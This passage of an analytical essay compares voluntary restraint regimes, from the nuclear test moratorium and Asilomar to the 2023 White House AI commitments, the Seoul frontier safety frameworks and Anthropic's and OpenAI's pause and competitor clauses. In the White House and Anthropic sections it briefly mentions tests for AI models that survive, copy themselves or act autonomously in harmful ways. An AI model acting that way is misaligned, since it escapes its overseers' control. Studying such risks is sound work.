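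When the first year ended, Eisenhower gave negotiators until 31 December 1959 to reach a workable agreement on inspection. TIME reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted American tests to resume, perhaps underground. In December the scientist Harold Brown telegraphed John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that foolproof detection was impossible and the United States should resume testing, according to the summary in the catalogue entry in the U.S. Department of State's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

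Eisenhower (1959) announced on 29 December, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, that the nuclear test moratorium would lapse two days later. The United States considered itself "free to resume" but would give notice before any test.

The deadline seems to have put little pressure on the Soviet negotiators. After it passed, they faced no American tests and no inspectors, just as before. The threat of renewed American testing probably had some effect, but the promise of advance notice weakened it.

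The United States held off testing for another twenty months, although it was now promising only to give notice before resuming. When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department urged him to resume testing because they thought the moratorium was delaying new weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union resumed first, in September 1961, and the United States followed. In October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as a 15-megaton American device also mentioned in ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections.

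In July 1963 the three powers met in Moscow, and within a month they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, although the Nuclear Museum notes that they still had no agreement on verification. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which the parties could detect from a distance. It allows underground tests, which they had argued about for five years, as long as the debris stays inside the testing country's borders. The National Security Archive judges that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

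Underground tests on both sides sometimes released radioactive gas that crossed borders, possibly breaching the rule on debris. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show an understanding that spared both governments public criticism over such releases.

The earlier game of two developers can show why detection mattered so much. In its repeated version, racing alone gained 1 immediately and lost 2 in every later round, because the rival always found out. Suppose instead that the rival finds out with probability *r*. The expected loss is then *r* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is still the chance of another round. Restraint is worthwhile only if

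*d* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*r*).

The threshold is 1/3 when detection is certain, as before. It rises to 2/3 if the rival would catch one breach in four, and to about 0.83 if the rival would catch one in ten. Two governments with the same expectations about the future might therefore trust each other to stop atmospheric tests but not underground ones, which are harder to detect.

### Were they regimes?

The biologists' pause had all four of Krasner's elements. Participants broadly accepted the principle that the new molecules might be dangerous and the norm that scientists should not make the riskiest ones until they knew more. The rules were to defer the two types of experiment, and the planned meeting and the NIH committee provided procedures. Participants also sacrificed short-term interests by pausing experiments in a competitive field and trusting their rivals to do the same. Fear of outside regulation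 helped motivate the pause, but that was a longer-term concern.

The recombinant DNA moratorium looks like a regime, although it lasted only seven months on its original terms. The rules changed when guidelines replaced the moratorium and again when those guidelines were relaxed, but the norm of precaution remained. Once NIH made following the guidelines a condition of funding, it became hard to tell how many scientists were following the norm and how many were protecting their grants.

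The nuclear test moratorium is a weaker case. It had a clear rule and a norm of reciprocal restraint, but the parties disagreed about what their instruments could detect. They also had no joint procedure for extending or ending the pause, or for investigating a suspicious tremor. The United States kept to the pause after December 1959 against military advice, which suggests something more than short-term calculation, but Eisenhower and Kennedy may simply have wanted to avoid the blame for resuming tests. The moratorium was probably closer to the limited wars that Jervis described, in which restraint lasts only as long as it suits both sides.

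The nuclear test moratorium had no joint forum for ending it, so a government that wanted to test again could only resume on its own, and its rival then had little reason to hold back. By contrast, Watson, who thought the biologists' moratorium was a mistake, could argue against it at Asilomar and vote. That moratorium ended, as he wanted, though not on his terms, and nobody had to break it.

### The argument over AI

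Writers on AI have made more use of Asilomar than of the test moratorium. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) presents it as a precedent for effective voluntary safety measures. Grace was more cautious. She found that Asilomar shared several of the features that make work on AI risk look unlikely to succeed, including a fairly novel danger, complex arguments about it and few chances to learn from mistakes. But it differed in that the biologists were dealing with experiments already on their agenda, and leading scientists in the field had raised the alarm. Luis Campos, a historian of science who helped organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, said in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways.

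One objection is that molecular biology was a small field. Grace cites Martin Rees, who suspected that this made consensus easier and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. On numbers alone, consensus may be easier in AI, because there are fewer frontier developers than there were scientists at Asilomar. But each developer has far more money at stake in a delay than a university laboratory did.

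Another difference is that NIH paid for most of the research and could make its rules a condition of funding, whereas frontier developers rely mainly on private money. This is a good explanation of why the guidelines lasted, but it explains less about the moratorium, which held without any funder enforcing it.

Berg doubted that the model would work for later disputes, such as the one over stem cells, because of economic self-interest and irreconcilable ethical views. His point about economic self-interest also applies to AI, though he was not writing about it. Grace offers some evidence on the other side, reporting that companies had strong incentives to follow the NIH guidelines and more money to spend on safety than universities did. But the guidelines allowed companies to keep working, so following them was an easier test than a pause would have been.

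The nuclear analogy has a different weakness, because training an AI model produces no blast or fallout to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring clusters of AI chips instead. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so the proposal estimates that the smallest cluster inspectors must monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year, to one twenty-seventh of its original size after three years. To slow this, the proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, which is presumably harder to observe than a cluster of chips.

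*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise draws on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons control for its "pause button", which would combine technical limits, tracking and regulatory authority. These precedents, like the missile limits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in 2026, come from formal arms control and offer little evidence about whether an unverified pause would hold.

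Asilomar also had an advantage nobody could have counted on, since the feared hazards did not appear and the rules could be loosened. Grace considers what the scientists would have done if the danger had looked much greater. They ruled out a small class of experiments altogether, but many wanted to get back to work and keep regulators away. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that their colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe but other people's might not be.

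## The 2023 White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on the risks of their technology. On 21 July the administration announced that these four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The administration had consulted twenty other countries, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

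The companies signed while the administration was drafting an executive order and asking Congress for a law. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, promised to use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but added that legislation was needed. He did not explain what would happen to a company that broke them. The threat of a law probably won few concessions, because the law had no date and signing did not exempt anyone from it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told the same outlet that big established firms like such arrangements because newcomers have no say in them.

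### Eight promises without dates

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sorts the commitments into three groups.

Under the heading of safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts attack them to find dangerous faults. The tests were to cover help with weapons, hacking, the models' ability to control physical systems and copy themselves, and social harms such as bias. The companies also promised to share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards.

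Under the heading of security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them and run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws.

The four promises in the trust category were to mark AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what each new model could and could not do, to research risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

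None of the eight commitments had a calendar date. The companies were to start at once, and to carry out the testing and reporting whenever they released a major new model. The commitment to mark AI-generated content applied only to products introduced after a company had developed its marking system, so a company could postpone it by taking longer to build the system.

Of the commitments, red-teaming bears most directly on the timing of safety measures. The administration described it as testing before release, but the companies did not specify how long before release it would happen or which outside experts would do it. A developer could claim to have kept its promise after giving those experts one afternoon with a finished model.

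The July commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else already on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release one model after another without having to test any of them under the commitments. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. This change was necessary because few of the new signatories were likely to overtake GPT-4. But the September version also has more qualifications. Companies had to give particular attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

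The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments therefore had no fixed end date, and a company that found them easy to keep had no reason to push for faster regulation.

The commitments clearly contain two of Krasner's four elements, principles and norms. The signatories accepted that frontier models could be dangerous and that developers owed the public some assurance before releasing them. The commitments contain few rules and almost no decision-making procedures. The closest they came to a procedure was a promise to join a forum for developing shared standards. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a bad test result should stop a release, or whether a company had broken a commitment.

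### Scoring sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The commitments do not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording and wrote criteria for each. For example, a company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

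Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had deliberately disclosed, such as in blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. The two agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame much of it on the vague wording of the commitments.

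The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the original seven's existing business practices were already closer to the commitments.

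| Group | Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red-teaming | 35% |
| Safety | Information sharing | 53% |
| Security | Protecting model weights | 23% |
| Security | Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Trust | Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Trust | Public reporting | 64% |
| Trust | Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Trust | Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

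The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave those companies full scores by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the highest result for any commitment.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, but the study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the score table. The higher figure is probably right, because the overall average of 53.3% matches the score table. That would mean ten companies scored zero on this commitment, not eleven.

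All 16 companies published what their models could do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the listed dangers. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, under agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. This looks like the pattern that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described in treaties, where compliance is highest when it requires little change. But that pattern cannot explain every result. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for finding flaws, even though these are fairly cheap and work better when more people know about them.

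### Compliance that nobody can see

A zero in the study means the researchers found too little public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. For example, Adobe did some internal red-teaming but got no point for it because it had not made clear which risks its tests covered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

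The average of 53.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many promises the companies kept. It is a better measure of what an outsider could know about their compliance, which matters nearly as much for a regime. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that finishes its safety work in secret may make its own model safer, but other developers will act as if the work had not been done, because it gives them no reason to believe that the developer is slowing down.

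Private disclosure between rivals could also have this effect. Six of the signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which developers share information about risks. They had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Expectations may have converged within this group even if the public could not see it. But its members were also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents, so their scores are weak evidence that the forum changed anyone's conduct.

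Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and what they would not have done otherwise. This would give such promises a date and help show whether they had any effect.

### A harsher standard

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judged voluntary commitments against six requirements from political theory and rated them "failing" on four. This was the worst result among the six arrangements compared, which included the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. The White House commitments were not rated separately from the pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024 and the developers' own safety policies.

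The package of White House commitments failed on legitimacy because officials and executives negotiated it without public debate or a vote in any legislature. It failed on accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what a company does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. It also failed on what political theorists call non-domination, since people affected by a release have no effective way to contest it, and on resilience, since nothing outside a company takes over if its internal safety governance breaks down.

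Rost rated the other two requirements "strained". One was the ability to correct mistakes. Companies can fix their own systems, and several have delayed releases after internal tests, but no outside body can make them do so. The other was that authority should sit at the right level of government, which is hard to apply to promises made by private companies.

Rost overstates the case by calling self-reporting the only accountability mechanism, because OpenAI and Anthropic had let a government institute test their models. Correcting this would probably not change the rating, because one missing condition is enough to fail under Rost's criteria, and the institute could not impose consequences.

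These criteria test legitimacy, whereas Krasner asked whether the parties' expectations converge. His definition does not require the public to have authorised the arrangement or to be able to challenge it, so a price-fixing cartel could meet it. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 had all four of his elements, but it would probably fail Rost's test because eleven scientists proposed it without consulting the public. The two approaches overlap on accountability, since Krasner's decision-making procedures also concern who decides when something goes wrong, and the White House commitments do badly on this point by either standard.

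Rost assigned the ratings alone and offers the findings as hypotheses. Six cases also cannot show whether the commitments are weak because they are voluntary or because the models are hard to evaluate.

### Preparing the ground for law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of these criticisms and reply that nobody meant the arrangement to be permanent. The administration called the commitments a "first step" towards binding obligations. On this view, a pledge lets companies and officials try out a practice and agree on terminology, and legislators later turn the parts that work into rules.

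Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government the results of their red-team tests and how they protected their weights, so two of the July promises became reporting requirements within about three months. The administration was already planning the order when the companies signed, so it is weaker evidence that the pledges led to these requirements than the timing suggests. The pledges may still have made the order easier to issue, because companies that had publicly promised to test their models could hardly object that testing was impossible.

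State law offers a more durable example. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report safety incidents and to publish a report with each new frontier model. The second requirement closely resembles the 2023 commitment on public reporting. Legislators could at least point to companies that were already publishing such reports, though the resemblance does not prove that the pledge led to the law.

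Pledges can also delay legislation by making it seem less urgent. When Biden left office, Congress had not passed the law that Zients had asked for.

### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 but did not undo the commitments. By their own terms they still applied, because no federal regulation had replaced them. But the administration that had obtained them was out of office, and the new one showed little interest in holding companies to them.

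Before the inauguration, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied in general terms, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. These answers are a poor guide to the companies' conduct, since Inflection and Scale AI had each scored 40% or less in the compliance study and Anthropic and Microsoft were among the top four.

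Around the start of March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website, apparently without announcing it. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the deletion. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By Krasner's reasoning, this is better for the norm than openly declaring that the promises no longer applied. But a rival that saw only the deletion would have had reason to expect less of Anthropic, even if the company kept its promises in private.

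## The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

The White House commitments had no dates, and most of the companies that made them were American. International summits involved more countries and eventually produced a deadline. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and that countries should deal with the danger together. In Krasner's terms, the declaration was mainly a statement of principles, and it did not oblige anyone to act by a particular time.

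Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the promised access to Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. At the Seoul summit a month later, companies agreed to a deadline.

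### What the companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group included the leading American developers, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA.

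AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists three outcomes that the signatories promised. The most detailed was that they would identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

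The second outcome was accountability, which meant assigning responsibilities and resources inside the company. The third was transparency. Companies would report publicly on how they were carrying out the other promises and give more detail to trusted parties such as their home governments. They also reaffirmed a list of practices that matches the eight White House commitments almost item by item.

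By the next summit, every signatory was to publish a safety framework demonstrating how it had met the Seoul commitments. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, 265 days after the commitments were announced.

The Seoul commitments contain more rules than the White House ones. They set a deadline, list what the frameworks must contain, and specify that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Their procedures are still limited. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". The commitments make no one responsible for collecting the frameworks, judging them or dealing with a company that publishes nothing. A company can also change its approach later if it explains its reasons in public.

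### Who published, and when

This table shows the number of days from the opening of the Paris summit. Some entries are ranges because they are based on a month or on the order in which frameworks appeared, rather than an exact date.

| Signatory | First framework | Days from 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | about 500 before |
| OpenAI | late 2023 | over 400 before |
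| Google DeepMind | by August 2024 | over 160 before |
| Magic, Naver | probably before 3 February 2025 | over 7 before |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 7 before |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 4 before |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | probably 6 to 10 February 2025 | 0 to 4 before |
| xAI | draft 10 February, final version 20 August 2025 | draft 0, final version 191 after |
| NVIDIA | by 26 March 2025 | up to 44 after |
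| IBM, Samsung | related documents only | |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | none by December 2025 | |

The dates for Meta and G42 come from AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) and a G42 press release (2025). The probable dates rest on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The list's order agrees with every date that other documents confirm. It puts Magic and Naver before Meta, and Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon between G42 and xAI.

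By this count, ten of the 20 signatories met the deadline with a finished framework and xAI met it with a draft. NVIDIA was late, although it may have had less time than the others, because the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) did not add the later signatories to the official list until 7 February. Six signatories published nothing. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

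Half of the 12 frameworks, counting xAI's draft, first appeared in the last eight days before the deadline. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post written when Meta published its framework, predicted that several more would follow within the week as companies tried to look as if they were meeting the deadline.

The bunching of publication dates doesn't show that the commitments led companies to write frameworks, since they might have written them anyway. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is better evidence of an effect, because it traces its own origin to the promise the company made in Seoul. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* likewise argues that Meta's decision to publish was not entirely voluntary, because the company had already promised to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise to publish one required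 nothing new of them.

xAI found the cheapest way to meet the date. In its draft, xAI (2025) expected the framework to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so the draft did not cover anything the company was then building. xAI also promised an updated version within three months. It missed that date, 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, and xAI (2025) issued the final version 102 days late. A summit had fixed the first date, while xAI had chosen the second itself and could let it pass.

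Publishing on time was also easier than fulfilling the commitment's terms. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the summit opened. It found that ten, including Meta, which had published a week early, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F.

### What the deadline bought

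If the deadline had produced hurried work, the later frameworks should be worse than the earlier ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of the 12 frameworks contained in March 2025, so they can be compared. The table lists the five developers that published before February 2025 in one column and the other seven in the next.

| Element | Five earlier developers | Seven later developers |
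|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 4 | 5 |
| Security for model weights | 4 | 7 |
| Safeguards on released models | 5 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 4 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 3 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 3 | 4 |
| Timing of evaluations | 5 | 4 |
| Internal or external oversight | 5 | 5 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 5 | 7 |

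The earlier developers' frameworks included 39 of 45 possible elements (87%), and the later ones included 45 of 63 (71%). But METR derived its nine elements from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three naturally had all nine. The other two early publishers, Magic and Naver, had 12 of 18 (67%), a slightly lower share than the later group.

The differences within the later group are much larger. G42's and Microsoft's frameworks had all nine elements, Meta's and Amazon's had eight, xAI's draft had five, and Cohere's and NVIDIA's had three. All seven companies had the same summit deadline, so it cannot explain why some wrote much fuller frameworks than others.

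METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence could count as much as a precise rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also graded the quality of detail. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI developers manage risk. They scored the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies received 0% for any criterion they did not mention, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

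The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. The other three early publishers averaged 14% and the seven later ones averaged 17%, so this grading is also no evidence that the deadline lowered quality. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding benchmark and graded the companies' written frameworks without checking whether the companies followed them. Several companies had revised their frameworks by then. G42, which came third with 24%, had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, as the researchers disclosed.

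Outside review was one of the weakest parts. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify their security measures, and each scored 25% for it. All 12 companies scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could publish their findings without interference. Companies did better on their internal procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%.

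The frameworks were vague on one of the hardest questions, how much risk a company would tolerate. The signatories had promised thresholds that somebody could check, yet every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Bargaining theory predicts such vagueness when an event sets the deadline, but the difficulty of measuring the risks, or a reluctance to make specific commitments, is a better explanation than haste. Anthropic and OpenAI were vague too, although they had written their first frameworks long before the deadline.

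xAI's framework became less specific after the deadline. According to Stelling and colleagues, the February draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version in August left the thresholds out. The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain such changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, which makes it hard for a rival to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

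### How the format spread

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Within 18 months, companies on three continents had adopted some version of the idea.

Some of them had help from the same advisers. G42 developed its framework with SaferAI and METR, and it was one of the two later frameworks to include all nine of METR's elements. METR also writes examples for companies to adapt, including a *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) based on the European Union's code of practice. Shared advisers make the documents more alike and complicate the evidence, because METR and SaferAI also supplied the two comparisons above.

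The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose members scored highest on the White House commitments, was another channel. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* reported that all six members with frontier models had frameworks, and that each covered at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously in harmful ways. METR counted 52 of a possible 54 elements for Forum members and 32 of 54 for the six other developers. As with the White House scores, the members' size may explain much of the gap, and G42 produced a complete framework without belonging to the Forum.

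The Seoul wording spread even further than the frameworks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments with similar language, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Yet the Chinese companies that had signed at Seoul did not publish frameworks by the deadline. Signing the commitments required much less of a company than publicly explaining when it would hold back a model.

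Similar documents could help expectations converge, as a regime requires, but some companies disagreed about the principles. Cohere excluded nuclear risks and self-replicating AI, among other risks, because it considered the research on them immature. Google accepted the principles but wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This resembles the assurance game described earlier, in which a developer slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same. A signatory that publishes nothing therefore gives companies like Google a reason to do less.

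### When the host changed the subject

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, while France held an AI Action Summit with different priorities. The participants' final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opened with the public interest, sustainable development and closing the digital divide between countries. The United States and Britain did not sign it. *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025), a blog post, suggested that the Americans did not want to join anything multilateral and that the British may have disliked the shift to a broader range of issues. It also mentioned critics who thought the statement was vague and said it ignored existential and national security risks.

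The companies had already agreed to the deadline when the subject changed, so the change didn't cancel it, but it probably made missing it less embarrassing. Britain and South Korea had announced the promises, and the French hosts had less reason to draw attention to companies that missed the deadline, especially as France's own Mistral AI was one of them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, relied on the Midas Project's count to describe the results.

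India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The Seoul signatories had set only the French summit as a deadline for publication, so a company that missed it did not face a second deadline in Delhi.

Publication of new frameworks had already stalled by then. METR counted 12 frameworks in March 2025 and the same 12 in the December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies revised their frameworks in the meantime, but the six signatories without one still had not published. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, had neither signed at Seoul nor published a framework. The stall is further evidence that the summit date mattered, although it may only mean that the companies most willing to publish had already done so.

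No international body reviews the frameworks. Outside groups grade them, but often have to rely on companies' own accounts of what they do. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, used companies' survey answers to judge frameworks "substantially implemented", and it could not tell how far at least two developers had implemented theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the best overall grade in the institute's July 2026 index of AI developers was a C+, for Anthropic.

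Governments have begun to give the documents some legal force. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply a framework to its AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Violations are also hard to prove when a framework is full of terms like "may" and "as appropriate".

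## Company promises to pause when safeguards are missing

A developer gives up little by publishing a safety framework, but it could lose its lead by stopping work because of one. Even so, more than half of the frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting work. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and weakened it in February 2026, a few months before Anthropic and OpenAI began pausing parts of their work.

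### How the 2023 promise worked

Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level paired dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, so the ASL-3 requirements were the ones that might soon stop its work.

The process began with a capability threshold. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that tested whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

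Anthropic then had to test its models for warning signs during training. The threshold covered anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of the cost of its training, so a model could not pass just because nobody had tried hard to bring out its abilities.

The policy required two kinds of safeguard for a model that reached the threshold. Containment measures had to ensure that criminals would probably fail to steal the model's weights and that states could steal them only at significant expense. Deployment measures included thorough red-teaming, and Anthropic would not release the model until this testing found no risk of catastrophe.

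As a last step, if the model was ready before the safeguards, Anthropic would pause until the safeguards were in place. It would stop training if containment measures were missing, but only delay the release if deployment measures were missing.

The safeguards are due when a model reaches the threshold rather than on a fixed date, so faster progress brings the deadline forward. If they aren't ready by then, the default is to halt. People in the company who want to release a model therefore have a reason to help those building its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later credited the policy with this effect. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

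But Anthropic also controlled the policy's thresholds, tests and wording. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and then extended the limit to six months, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some were good. For instance, hurried evaluations had left less time to improve the methods. In Krasner's terms these were changes of rules, because Anthropic still accepted that it must not train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

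### Clauses about competitors

A developer that promises to pause has to decide what it will do if its rivals carry on. When Anthropic set its safety levels in 2023, it made no allowance for rivals, writing in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make such a risk acceptable from its own. A rival that believed this could count on Anthropic to slow down. That helps if the rival also wants to slow down, but it tempts a rival that would rather get ahead to keep racing.

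In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had gone further by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI later described the clause as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

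If a careful leading developer believed the clause, it could spend longer on safety without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But the clause also rewarded whoever got close first, and it let OpenAI judge whether a competitor was close enough and careful enough. A company has reasons to doubt that its nearest competitor qualifies. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 no longer contained the promise, according to Euronews (2026), but the charter was still on its website in June, so rivals could not tell whether the promise still stood.

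The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework took almost the opposite approach, allowing the company to lower its own safety requirements if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. The clause gives competitors a reason for restraint only if they would mind OpenAI becoming faster and less careful. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

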